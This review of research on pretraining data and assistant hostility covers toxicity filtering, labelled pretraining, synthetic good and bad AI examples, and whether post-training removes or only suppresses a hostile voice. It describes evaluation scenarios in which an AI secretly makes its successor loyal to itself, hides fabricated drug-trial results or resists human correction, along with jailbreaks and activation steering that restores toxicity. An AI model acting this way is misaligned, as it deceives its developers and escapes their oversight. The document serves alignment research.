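These reductions are weaker evidence about causes than they seem. Penalising toxic tokens teaches a model to avoid them, whether or not the passages containing them made it toxic. Removing those passages is a better test of cause, and doing so had only a modest effect in the first experiment. Coalson and colleagues suggest that a model can still learn toxicity from the toxic text that remains. This is plausible, but it would also mean that no small set of documents is solely responsible. The classifier filter is better evidence of a causal effect, because it only replaced toxic documents with clean ones, and toxicity in Pythia-1B fell by about 40 per cent.

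It is also doubtful that IF-Guide stopped the model from learning how to be toxic. Coalson and colleagues report that toxic words became likely in the intermediate layers of the untreated model and the DPO model, but received almost no probability in those of the IF-Guide model. However, they also calculated the average difference in final-layer activations between toxic and harmless prompts. When they subtracted this direction from the IF-Guide model's activations, the model produced at least one toxic continuation for every prompt. IF-Guide therefore seems more likely to have suppressed the ability than removed it. The test is not decisive, because changing final-layer activations affects word choice almost directly and could produce abusive words without restoring a coherent hostile voice.

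None of these studies varied how much ridicule of people seeking help a corpus contained and then measured replies to sincere requests. To prepare such an experiment, researchers could use influence functions to estimate which training passages contribute most to insulting replies to ordinary requests, rather than to toxic sentences in general. If the most influential passages were mostly forum threads, that would support the simulator view, while scornful characters in novels would fit the persona selection model better. The researchers would then need to train one model with those passages and another with harmless replacements of the same length, give both the same post-training, and send each the same sincere requests many thousands of times.

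## Does removing abusive text from the training data help?

Developers can filter abusive text out of a corpus before pretraining. Strict filters make base models less toxic, but it is much less clear that they make the finished assistant less hostile. In one experiment, models pretrained on more abusive text produced less of it after post-training.

### The case for filtering

Post-training may only make insults less likely, either everywhere (suppression) or in conversations that resemble the training examples (masking), so a cue or a sampling error could still trigger them. Supporters of filtering argue that this couldn't happen in a model that never learned a hostile voice.

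Filtering training data can keep a model from learning some kinds of knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to stop models from learning medicine. They used a classifier to find the medical tokens in a corpus of educational web pages and replaced them with a placeholder. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, then scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions but did no worse in subjects outside biology. Restoring its medical knowledge with further training took 13 times as much text as it did for a model that had learned medicine and then gone through an "unlearning" procedure.

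*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports similar success from filtering out text related to biological weapons. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore the missing knowledge.

Rudeness is harder to filter out than specialist knowledge, because an insult requires no rare facts. Phrases like "get lost" consist of everyday words and appear in novels, news reports about bullying and advice on how to deal with it. Rathi and Radford point out that filtered training text still contains the "toxic" words in other contexts. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can durably prevent a model from learning precise knowledge, but not from developing what they call propensities, such as toxicity.

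That is only a hypothesis, but image generators seem to behave similarly. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that they still produced unsafe pictures after training only on images that a classifier had not labelled unsafe. The rate was 9.6 per cent in the version with the safest text-processing component, and unsafe images that the classifier had missed did not explain it. If image generators can combine what they learn from safe pictures into unsafe ones, language models can probably produce insults after training only on polite text.

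### What strict filters achieved and what they cost

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on the web corpus C4, then trained new copies on versions of C4 without the documents that Perspective scored above a set level for toxicity. The strictest filter kept 22 per cent of the documents. Training on these lowered the share of harmless openings that led to toxic text from 44 to 17 per cent on the *RealToxicityPrompts* test.

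Welbl and colleagues got a better result by leaving the training text alone and checking the output. They used a second classifier to choose among up to four attempts at each continuation, and the figure fell to 5 per cent. The strictest filter on the training text also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, roughly as poor as an unfiltered model less than a third of its size.

Two years later, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) ran a larger study, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, in which they pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each. Some of their filters removed documents that scored above one of five Perspective thresholds, and another removed any document containing a word from a list of obscenities. They also tried an "inverse" filter, which removed the least toxic documents. They then trained the models further on labelled examples and tested how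 well the models recognised toxic text and answered questions on unrelated subjects.

The table gives some of their results for C4. The last two columns show the percentage change compared with the unfiltered model.

| Documents removed | Text kept | Rate of toxic output after harmless openings | Recognising toxicity | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The least toxic | 92% | 49.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |
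| None | 100% | 41.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Scores above 0.95 | 98% | 41.9% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| Scores above 0.7 | 86% | 34.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Scores above 0.5 | 76% | 30.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Scores above 0.3 | 61% | 19.8% | −5.2% | −2.7% |

Removing the most toxic 2 per cent of the text had almost no effect on toxic output. The strictest filter halved toxic output, but it also made the model worse at recognising toxicity. Most of this loss came from examples people had written to fool classifiers. On the hardest set of these, accuracy fell from 84.2 to 75.6 per cent, compared with a fall from 91.2 to 89.4 per cent on a more ordinary set. The model still recognised plain abuse but had more trouble with disguised abuse, which is probably closer to polite contempt.

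Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have answered questions worse simply because they had less text to learn from. This can't be the whole explanation, because the inverse filter also removed text and the model's answers improved. But the researchers did not remove the same amount of text at random for comparison. They also trained each model only once, so differences of one or two per cent may be due to chance.

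Filters for other purposes can work against a toxicity filter. Longpre and colleagues also tested a common quality filter, which keeps text that resembles Wikipedia, books and a few chosen websites. In its mildest form it improved question answering by 2.5 per cent, but it raised toxic output after harmless openings from 41.8 to 46.0 per cent. One likely reason is that books score well for quality but contain a lot of swearing and sexual content. That doesn't fully explain the result, because removing the highest-quality text also made the models more toxic.

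Longpre and colleagues also removed whole types of source from the Pile, a collection of text from 22 sources. One type, conversational text, consisted of emails, subtitles, posts from the technology site Hacker News and chat logs about the Ubuntu operating system, where people often ask for technical help. Removing it hardly changed the overall toxicity of the model's output (up 0.4 per cent), while removing books lowered it by 6.2 per cent. This is weak evidence against the idea that models learn hostility mainly from conversations between users. However, the conversational sources made up only about 1 per cent of the Pile, and its general web pages probably contained many more forum threads. The test also measured how models continue sentences, not how they reply to requests.

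### Harm to text by and about minority groups

The classifiers behind these filters make mistakes that affect some groups more than others. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons. The people who label the training examples are often unfamiliar with African-American English and mistake it for abuse. Many abusive comments also target minorities, so a classifier learns to treat words such as "gay" and "Muslim" as signs of toxicity.

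Xu and colleagues tested four ways of making GPT-2 less toxic after pretraining, including steering and further training on non-toxic comments. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. One steering method roughly doubled perplexity on harmless tweets in what they call White-Aligned English, but multiplied it by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. Every method also made GPT-2 more likely to change the subject when given the first half of a tweet in African-American English.

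Welbl and colleagues found the same pattern after filtering the pretraining text. Their unfiltered model predicted text about male and female actors about equally well. Filtering made its predictions worse for both, but more so for women. Filtering also worsened predictions more for tweets in African-American English, which the unfiltered model already predicted less well. An assistant with this problem might misunderstand some people who ask it for help, though it would not ridicule them.

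The same bias affects the measurements. Human raters disagreed with most of the high toxicity scores that Perspective gave to text from the heavily filtered models. Of the most strictly filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30 per cent contained the word "gay". The 17 per cent figure for harmless openings therefore probably exaggerates how toxic the model still was. Human raters also judged that filtering had made continuations of prompts in both dialects less toxic, so filtering worked somewhat better than the automatic scores indicate.

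### An experiment that added abuse

All these tests of pretraining filters used base models, or models trained further for a narrow task. The public mostly uses assistants, so a filter's effect after post-training matters more. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this by adding abusive text instead of removing it.

The researchers trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on a fixed amount of text from C4, which they treated as clean, and varying amounts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. 4chan's share ranged from 0 to 25 per cent in five-point steps, which raised the total from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models for each mixture.

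They then had the models continue 3,000 prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* and 3,000 from Toxigen, a collection of harmless and hateful statements about 13 demographic groups. Perspective scored the continuations from 0 to 100. On Toxigen, the base model trained only on C4 scored 41.4 and the one trained with 10 per cent 4chan text scored 49.5, so at this stage more abuse in the training text meant more in the output.

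Post-training reversed the order of the two models' scores. After DPO, the model whose training data was 10 per cent 4chan text scored 27.5, compared with 38.9 for the model trained without any. After SFT the difference was small, at 37.6 compared with 39.3.

| Share of 4chan text | Toxigen, after SFT | Toxigen, after DPO | *RealToxicityPrompts*, after SFT | *RealToxicityPrompts*, after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
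| 0% | 39.3 | 38.9 | 28.0 | 29.7 |
| 5% | 38.4 | 33.9 | 26.2 | 19.9 |
| 10% | 37.6 | 27.5 | 25.8 | 13.0 |
| 15% | 37.5 | 26.9 | 25.8 | 13.2 |
| 20% | 38.2 | 29.3 | 26.4 | 16.0 |

DPO lowered the Toxigen score by less than 3 points for the clean model and by 22 points for the model trained on 10 per cent 4chan text. The benefit levelled off at 10 to 15 per cent 4chan text and shrank above that. An instruction to be respectful and avoid toxic content had a similar effect, lowering the clean model's score to 32.1 and the other model's to 29.1.

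### Why abuse might make a model easier to correct

Li and colleagues explain the result by the way a model represents concepts. A network often represents a feature, such as toxicity, as a direction in its activations. It has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so the directions overlap. Li and colleagues call this overlap entanglement and define it for a feature i as follows:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all other features j

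Here vᵢ is the direction of feature i, scaled to length 1. The product vᵢ · vⱼ is 0 if the two directions are at right angles, and 1 or −1 if they lie along the same line. A feature's entanglement is its largest overlap with any other feature. If toxicity overlaps heavily with informality, for example, training a model to be less toxic will also make it more formal.

The researchers first studied entanglement in a toy network with four dimensions. They trained it on text from three Markov chains, random processes that choose each symbol according to the one before it. Each chain produced four distinct sequences, which gave the network 12 features to represent. Only four directions can all be at right angles in four dimensions, so some of the 12 features must overlap. At least one must have an entanglement of at least √(8 / (11 × 4)), or about 0.43.

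Li and colleagues made one chain rarer than the others and trained the network ten times at each level of rarity. When the chain was very rare, its features were more entangled than those of the other chains, whose average entanglement was around 0.8. As the chain became more common, the entanglement of its features dropped sharply towards that average. By analogy, a model trained on more abusive text may represent toxicity in a more distinct direction, which it uses less for other things.

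There is some evidence that this happened in Olmo-1B. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect toxic statements from the activations of the model's attention heads, the components that combine information from different tokens. The classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate on average when 4chan made up 25 per cent of the training text, and more of the heads yielded very accurate classifiers. This shows only that toxicity was easier to detect. The researchers did not measure how much the direction for toxicity overlapped with others in Olmo-1B, so the evidence for the central step in the explanation comes from the toy network.

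As a further test, Li and colleagues steered the models by changing the activations of 30 attention heads to make the output less toxic. They also recorded each model's loss on ordinary web text as a rough measure of lost fluency.

| Model and steering strength | Toxigen | *RealToxicityPrompts* | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, none | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean, weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean, medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
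| Clean, strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan, none | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan, medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan, strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Strong steering almost eliminated toxic output from the model trained with 4chan text, but its loss rose by 0.61, which means the probability it gave to the correct next token fell by nearly half on average. The clean model's loss rose by only 0.28. Some increase in loss is unavoidable because even a less entangled direction overlaps with others, so a large push along it also changes features unrelated to toxicity.

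At the same steering strength, the 4chan model lost more fluency than the clean one, although the entanglement account seems to predict that it would lose less. This may be because the same nominal strength had a larger effect on the 4chan model, whose toxicity also fell further. Comparing the models at similar levels of toxicity is therefore fairer. On Toxigen, weak steering made the 4chan model less toxic than strong steering made the clean one, and at a much lower loss. This advantage nearly disappears on RealToxicityPrompts, where medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean one gave similar toxicity (14.3 and 13.3) at almost the same loss.

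### Doubts about the 4chan result

The DPO result is surprising and deserves attention, but the models were very small. Even the best scored only about 33 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing gives 25 per cent. Reflection AI trained its 2026 model Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, roughly a thousand times as many as these models were trained on. That much text may contain enough abuse for a larger model to learn a distinct representation of toxicity, even if abuse makes up a tiny share of the corpus.

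The experiment also doesn't show that the abuse in the 4chan posts was what helped. The posts gave the models more text overall, and much of it was informal conversation, which may be less common in C4. Training on conversation might by itself make a model respond better to DPO. Adding the same amount of text from a civil forum instead would test this, but Li and colleagues did not make that comparison.

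Their clean corpus, C4, also contained some toxic pages, as Mendu and colleagues found. The experiment therefore compared training on a little abuse with training on a lot. It provides less evidence about the effect of removing the little that remained.

The source also suited the test unusually well. The posts came from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, and Toxigen consists of statements about demographic groups. A model that learned a distinct direction for hatred of minorities might still have none for scorn towards someone who asks an obvious question. None of the prompts were requests for help. A model could also get a low Perspective score by being sarcastic rather than kind.

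In a separate test, Li and colleagues attacked the models with adversarial prompts, generated by an automated search to make a model comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded about as often against the 4chan model (82 per cent) as against the clean one (80 per cent). With strong steering, it succeeded 38.5 per cent of the time against the 4chan model and 46 per cent against the clean one, a difference of 15 prompts out of 200 that could be due to chance.

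### Related results since 2025

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with larger models. The closest supporting result comes from *Safety Pretraining*, in which Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) graded web documents from 0 (safe) to 5 and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters. After pretraining, they trained each model first on dialogues that included refusals of harmful requests, then on school mathematics problems. The second step often weakens what a model has learned about refusing. Afterwards, a model pretrained on unfiltered text complied with 38.8 per cent of harmful requests, while one pretrained only on documents graded 0 complied with 43.8 per cent.

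Maini and colleagues suggest that the second model had never seen unsafe patterns and so could not learn how to respond to them. But keeping only the safest documents also narrows the range of subjects and styles, which could also explain the result. Complying with harmful requests is also a different failing from rudeness, since a model that complies too readily is, if anything, too eager to please.

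O'Brien and colleagues tested models from the same project and found that the filtered versions were not consistently harder to corrupt with further training than the unfiltered ones. This result is weaker than the finding that filtering does harm, but it also undermines the idea that a filtered model is safe because it never learned the behaviour.

In an apparently contrary result, Rathi and Radford found that when they trained their models to refuse medical questions, the model without medical tokens refused twice as often as the unfiltered one. They attribute this to the model only having to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Toxicity offers no such shortcut, because abusive text uses familiar words in abusive ways. When they removed whole documents instead of individual tokens, as most toxicity filters do, the model learned the task poorly and refused ordinary requests almost as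 often as medical ones.

The effects of filtering may also fade during later training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that the gap between models trained with and without filtering of text about AI largely disappeared after post-training. In *No Safe Dose*, fine-tuning made image generators less safe again even when their original training data had been filtered. Filtering the post-training examples is not a complete solution either, since *Optimus* (2025) reports that toxic examples a filter missed could still make a chatbot toxic.

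### What developers say they filter

Toxicity filters used to be much less common than quality filters. Longpre and colleagues listed 17 well-known language models with training data from 2018 to 2022. All 17 used a quality filter, but only four had a recorded toxicity filter: Google's T5 and LaMDA, DeepMind's Chinchilla, and BLOOM, which an international group of researchers built. T5's filter was a list of bad words.

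Rathi and Radford, citing documents from OpenAI, Google, Meta and others, write that by 2026 most leading companies used basic data filtering as part of their safety work. But "basic" covers a wide range of practices, and a company that filters out instructions for making weapons may leave insults in. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists sexually explicit material, personal data and duplicates among the material the company filtered out, but does not mention insults.

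Companies have reasons to leave abusive text in the training data. Longpre and colleagues advise developers to ensure that a model can recognise toxic text and to reduce toxic output after pretraining. Filtering may also do the largest models more harm than good. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that a large enough model, with enough training, made better predictions after learning from unfiltered text than from filtered text. That study tested filters for quality, not toxicity.

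A company that wanted to remove only the ridicule of people seeking help would need a filter that, unlike any of these, judges each reply together with the request. The filter would also have to keep blunt but useful corrections, or the model might learn to be polite instead of telling people what they got wrong.

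## Labelling bad text or adding good examples

Developers can label abusive text instead of filtering it out, so that the model learns to distinguish it from other text and they can ask for text that isn't abusive. They can also keep the abusive text unlabelled and add examples of the behaviour they want. Both methods worked better than filtering in several experiments, though none of them measured ridicule of people asking for help.

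### Labels for good and bad text

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens from the Pile. A classifier scored every sentence for toxicity. In the method that worked best, called conditional training, the researchers put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence, depending on its score. The model then learned to predict the marked text in the usual way. To generate text, they gave the model the good marker first.

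The mixture formula for kinds of thread helps to explain why this works. For a sentence s, it becomes:

P(s | text) = P(good | text) × P(s | good, text) + P(bad | text) × P(s | bad, text)

Standard pretraining teaches a model only the total on the left. Training with markers teaches it the two kinds of sentence separately. When a sentence starts with the good marker, the model should then write only the first kind, even if the text so far resembles a mocking thread.

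Korbak and colleagues had each model write 4,096 passages without a prompt. The average toxicity score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.0141 after standard pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training. Conditional training did not make the model worse at predicting the last word of a passage. Filtering gave the second-lowest toxicity score but did make the model worse at this task.

The markers worked better the earlier they were introduced. The researchers started using them partway through pretraining in two standard models, one at the halfway point and the other after nine-tenths of the training. Both remained more toxic than the model that had markers from the start, and the one that got them later was more toxic than the other. Even the final tenth of the pretraining text is far more than developers usually use for fine-tuning.

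However, the good marker did not fully override the context. Korbak and colleagues had InstructGPT write prompts meant to draw offensive replies, and over ten rounds it wrote new prompts modelled on the most successful ones. The replies grew more toxic with no sign of levelling off, although they remained up to ten times less toxic than the standard model's. The model that resisted these attacks best was trained with a penalty for predicting toxic sentences, similar to IF-Guide's penalty for toxic tokens, but it also became very poor at predicting the last word of a passage.

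Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, wrote their labels in plain text. One method, MEDA, puts a toxicity score in front of a passage, and the other, INST, puts an instruction or description there. Applied to an invented remark, they would produce these training lines:

- **MEDA:** toxicity: 0.5 Only an idiot would ask that.
- **INST:** This is a toxic post. Post: Only an idiot would ask that.

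Real passages were up to 2,000 tokens long. Those that scored below 0.1 could get a non-toxic label, and those between 0.1 and the cutoff for toxic text got none. The researchers also left some clearly toxic and clearly harmless passages unlabelled, so that the model still learned from text in its ordinary form. With INST, about two-thirds of all passages had no label. Crude labels worked better than precise ones. In one of the smaller models, using exact scores such as 0.67 reduced toxicity by 7 per cent, while standard MEDA reduced it by 36 per cent.

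They tested models with 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters on *RealToxicityPrompts*, putting the non-toxic label before each prompt, and measured the chance that at least one of 25 continuations would be toxic. On average, INST lowered this chance by 61 per cent and MEDA by 54 per cent. A filter that replaced toxic passages with harmless ones lowered it by 17 per cent. In a larger model, with 8.3 billion parameters, INST lowered it by 70 per cent and the filter by 20 per cent.

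The label in the prompt accounted for about 54 points of INST's 61-point advantage. Without the label, the model was probably more toxic than the filtered one. A developer who uses this method therefore has to include the label whenever the model writes.

The study may also help explain why filtering made models worse at recognising toxicity in the experiments by Longpre and colleagues. Detection of offensive text improved slightly when Prabhumoye and colleagues replaced toxic passages with harmless ones, but got 8 per cent worse when they removed toxic documents without replacing them. The loss of text might have caused the drop, although the filter removed only 2.5 per cent of the documents, which seems too few to explain it. The comparison also involved just one model of each kind.

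A model trained on labelled text can still write hostile replies, and the label gives people a way to trigger them. Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that the toxic label would make their models write toxic text. A company that runs its own assistant can stop users from adding the label, but anyone who downloads an open model can use it.

The labels are also wrong wherever the classifier is wrong. It would probably label polite contempt as non-toxic, and the model would then learn it as an example of non-toxic text. Neither study turned its models into assistants, so it is unclear how much of the benefit would have remained after post-training. Google later used such labels on a fraction of the pretraining text for PaLM 2, and Korbak and colleagues report good results for toxicity.

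### Adding examples of well-behaved AI

Labels mark which text is bad, but they don't show a model how an assistant should behave. *Alignment Pretraining* tested whether added examples could show this. The study varied text about AI systems, not text that abuses people seeking help, so it applies to ridicule only by analogy.

The researchers compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then, in a final stage of pretraining called midtraining, on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text. One model was trained on the unfiltered text. For another, the researchers used a list of keywords to remove most documents about AI, about 9 per cent of the web text, and replaced them with other documents. The remaining two were trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. One model's synthetic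 documents described AI systems behaving badly, and the other's described them behaving well.

To measure the effect, the researchers wrote 4,174 questions with the help of Claude Opus 4.5. Each gives an AI two possible actions, one of which is misaligned, meaning that it serves the AI's own ends against its developers' wishes. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either give the successor the goals the developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. For 2,671 questions, other models wrote thousands of documents about similar situations, including news articles, lecture transcripts and film plots. The other 1,503 questions had no matching documents.

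Before post-training, the model trained on unfiltered text chose the misaligned action in 45 per cent of the questions with matching documents. Filtering out text about AI lowered this to 31 per cent, while adding bad examples raised it to 51 per cent and adding good examples lowered it to 9 per cent. On the questions without matching documents, good examples worked just as well, lowering the rate from 40 to 6 per cent, but bad examples made no difference.

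All four models then went through the same post-training on about 2 million example dialogues, followed by DPO. The table shows the results for the questions with matching documents. In the last column, the models were also instructed to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The last four rows are for other models that received synthetic documents only late in pretraining.

| Training text | Misaligned choices before post-training | Misaligned choices after post-training |
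|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 34% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 28% |
| Bad examples throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Good examples throughout | 9% | 9% |
| Bad examples in midtraining only | 67% | 42% |
| Bad examples in an extra stage at the end | 74% | 43% |
| Good examples in midtraining only | 6% | 14% |
| Good examples in an extra stage at the end | 1% | 9% |

The good examples clearly had an effect that lasted through post-training. They also lowered the models' average score on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points. Combining them with filtering reduced the final rate only slightly further, to 7 per cent.

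However, a developer could reach similar rates without such documents. Given the same instruction, the post-trained open model OLMo-2 7B chose the misaligned action 8 per cent of the time, and OLMo-3 7B did so 13 per cent of the time. These models differed from the study's models in many ways, including more extensive post-training, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered. But it suggests that the unfiltered model's 34 per cent was fairly easy to improve on.

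### Bad examples that seemed to help

Surprisingly, the model given bad examples throughout pretraining ended up better than the unfiltered one, at 21 per cent compared with 34 per cent. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to correct in post-training, as Li and colleagues found with 4chan text.

Two details weaken this explanation. Models that received bad examples only late in pretraining stayed worse than the unfiltered model after post-training, so exposure alone was not enough. The model with bad examples throughout had also begun to make fewer misaligned choices early in midtraining, before post-training, although the share of bad documents had not changed. The researchers could not explain this. They trained each model only once, so some of the effect may be due to chance.

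The researchers also tested the models with multiple-choice questions about Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. One question is whether it is all right to destroy someone's business as payback, and two of the four answers favour revenge. Before post-training, the model with good examples scored lower than the unfiltered model on Machiavellianism and psychopathy, but post-training removed most of the differences between the models.

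These traits resemble contempt for a user more than secret loyalty in a successor does, so this result may be more relevant to ridicule. It suggests that ordinary post-training can influence unpleasant traits more than the examples in pretraining do. The models also differed little in agreeableness and the other standard personality traits, even before post-training. The researchers conclude that their documents may have had a fairly narrow effect on personality.

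A separate comparison supports this. The researchers added fiction with kind AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a cheerful and loyal AI companion. These stories reduced misaligned choices much less than documents about specific high-stakes decisions did, perhaps partly because the stories contained a lot of plot and scenery.

If rudeness works the same way, stories about friendly machines would do little to protect someone who asks an obvious question from ridicule. The added text would need to show an assistant patiently answering obvious questions or requests for a fifth revision.

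### Writing the assistant into pretraining

The documents in *Alignment Pretraining* mostly described what an AI did. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, from August 2026, went further and had the assistant speak in the pretraining text. The idea builds on the persona selection model. If post-training selects the assistant from characters the language model already knows, a developer can add a suitable character to the pretraining text.

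The researchers selected every harmful document from the sample of Dolma 3 that they had graded for harm, along with harmless documents containing the same total number of tokens. Together these made up about a tenth of the documents. They gave another model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a constitution of 35 articles on topics such as dignity, honesty and relationships. For each selected document, Qwen read the text up to a random point and wrote a short first-person comment on it, drawing on the constitution.

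These comments, which the study calls reflections, averaged 53 tokens and made up only 0.55 per cent of the training text. Each followed a special marker that would later open the assistant's replies. The researchers also prevented the rest of the document from drawing on the reflection, so the model learned to predict that text as if the reflection were not there. A hostile thread could therefore stay in the corpus with its original wording and a character's disapproving comment in the middle.

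Post-training used 300,000 example conversations, with answers written by the same Qwen model in the same voice. The researchers call this persona binding because it ties the character in the reflections to the assistant's role.

They compared five versions of the training:

- standard pretraining
- pretraining with harmful documents filtered out
- reflections from the start
- reflections only in midtraining
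- reflections from the start and again in midtraining

They did this with models of 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, and models of 3 billion parameters, trained on 500 billion.

One test had 678 questions about what to do in everyday situations, each with four options, and only one option followed the constitution. In one question, a healthy man has decided to donate a kidney to a stranger, and his uneasy brother must choose whether to help with the paperwork or get in the way. The larger model with reflections from the start answered 66.7 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 55.2 per cent for the standard model.

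Another test used moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted. For example, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must decide whether to report them. The larger model with early reflections chose the risky action, such as hiding the fabrication, 18 percentage points less often than the standard model. The one exception was dilemmas about resisting human correction, where the standard model did best.

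Reflections also made the models more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to comply with a harmful request. The models did not refuse harmless requests more often, and their general abilities stayed broadly the same.

The reflections had little visible effect until post-training. Just before post-training, the larger model with early reflections scored 52.1 per cent on the constitution questions and the standard one scored 49.3 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. On the dilemmas, the gap between them was 2.8 points before post-training and 18.2 points after it. A developer who tested only the base models might have concluded that the reflections had failed.

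When post-training used the same requests with ordinary answers, the early reflections lost most of their extra benefit on the dilemmas. The success rate of jailbreaks rose from 12 to 39 per cent for the model with reflections both early and late. A company that writes a patient character into pretraining might therefore gain little if its post-training examples use a different voice.

A further experiment shows that the assistant did learn something from the reflections. The reflections and the post-training answers both cited articles of the constitution by number. The researchers removed every post-training example that cited a particular article, then checked whether the assistant still cited it. The standard model never did. The model with early reflections still cited it at 21 per cent of its usual rate, averaged over five articles. It must have learned those citations in pretraining,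 since post-training no longer contained them. But citing an article is easier than acting on it, so this is only modest evidence about behaviour.

The wording of the reflections may also matter. Smaller models trained with third-person comments or plain summaries of the document scored close to those with standard pretraining on the constitution questions. Reflections on harmful documents alone also worked less well than reflections on both harmful and harmless ones. But the differences between the smaller models were slight, and even the best of the five main versions scored 37 per cent, where guessing gives 25.

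After the researchers trained the finished models on chemistry lessons, all of them became much easier to jailbreak and did worse on the constitution questions and the dilemmas. The models with early reflections kept their lead on the questions and dilemmas. Mixing in some of the original safety examples, equal to 5 per cent of the chemistry set, largely repaired the damage in every model.

### Early or late insertion

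Early reflections clearly worked better than late ones on the constitution questions and the dilemmas. The table shows how many percentage points higher the model with reflections from the start scored.

| Test | Lead over standard, 1.7B | Lead over standard, 3B | Lead over late reflections, 1.7B | Lead over late reflections, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 2 | 18 | 4 | 19 |
| Hardest constitution questions | 6 | 18 | 7 | 14 |

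The early and late models learned from the same reflections, but the late one saw them in a special stage that replaced the normal end of pretraining. That stage can't explain why the late model did worse, because the model with reflections both early and late went through it too and did about as well as the early one. The early model's lead was greater at the larger of the two sizes tested, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the larger models also had five times as much training text.

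Late reflections matched or slightly beat early ones at resisting jailbreaks. In *Alignment Pretraining*, too, good examples worked about as well when they came at the end. An extra stage with 500 million tokens of them gave the same final rate of misaligned choices, 9 per cent, as more than ten times that amount spread throughout pretraining. On the questions without matching documents, the examples spread throughout pretraining did only slightly better, at 7 per cent compared with 9.

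Late training may be enough for behaviour that the examples show directly, which would reconcile these results. The good examples in *Alignment Pretraining* described AI systems making the kinds of choices the questions asked about, and post-training in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* included refusals of harmful requests. There were no such examples for the moral dilemmas, so the models had to apply general values to new situations, and early training may matter more for that. This is a guess, since the two studies also differed in their documents, post-training and tests.

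If it is right, a developer could add examples of patient answers late in pretraining and expect the model to be more patient with similar requests. It would improve less on unusual requests, which may be the most likely to draw an insult. Adding bad examples late can also do harm. In *Alignment Pretraining*, bad examples left a model worse than the unfiltered one after post-training only when they came late. A batch of mocking forum threads could therefore do more damage at the end of pretraining than if it were spread throughout.

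## Does post-training remove the hostile voice or only make it rarer?

Developers who leave abusive text in the pretraining data rely on post-training to keep abuse out of the assistant's replies. The finished assistant is usually polite, either because it can no longer ridicule people or because it still can but rarely does. Only in the second case could something in a conversation trigger ridicule.

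### Removal, suppression and masking

The mixture formula makes the difference precise. With just two voices, hostile and civil, it becomes:

P(reply | text) = P(hostile | text) × P(reply | hostile, text) + P(civil | text) × P(reply | civil, text)

Removal destroys the model's ability to predict how a hostile speaker would reply to a text, P(reply | hostile, text). Suppression preserves that ability but lowers the probability of the hostile voice, P(hostile | text), for every text. Masking lowers this probability only for text that resembles the post-training dialogues, so on a forum page the hostile voice would be as likely as it was in the base model.

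The earlier worked example, with its invented numbers, put the odds of a mocking thread at 2:98 and made a hostile reply 60 times as likely in a mocking thread as elsewhere. Suppose post-training suppresses the hostile voice by cutting these odds by a factor of 1,000, to 2:98,000. One hostile reply then raises the chance that the thread is a mocking one to only 0.1 per cent, compared with 55 per cent before, but two raise it to 7 per cent and three to 82 per cent. Even strong suppression can therefore fail after a few hostile replies, though probably less quickly than in this example. Under masking, the odds on a forum page would still be 2:98, and one hostile reply would still raise the chance to 55 per cent.

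| Outcome | Insults in the assistant's replies | Insults when the model continues a hostile forum page | Effect of steering towards hostility | Further training needed to restore the voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | None | None | No coherent hostility | About as much as it took to learn |
| Suppression | Rarer | Rarer than in the base model | Hostility returns | Little |
| Masking | Rarer | As common as in the base model | Hostility returns | Little |

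Post-training probably does not remove the hostile voice, because a typical assistant will still write an insulting boss character for a novelist who asks for one. However, writing a villain on request might depend on different parts of the model than producing an insult that nobody requested.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect suppression. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, start from a standard result about training that rewards good replies and penalises the model for moving far from its starting point. If such training worked perfectly, it would give:

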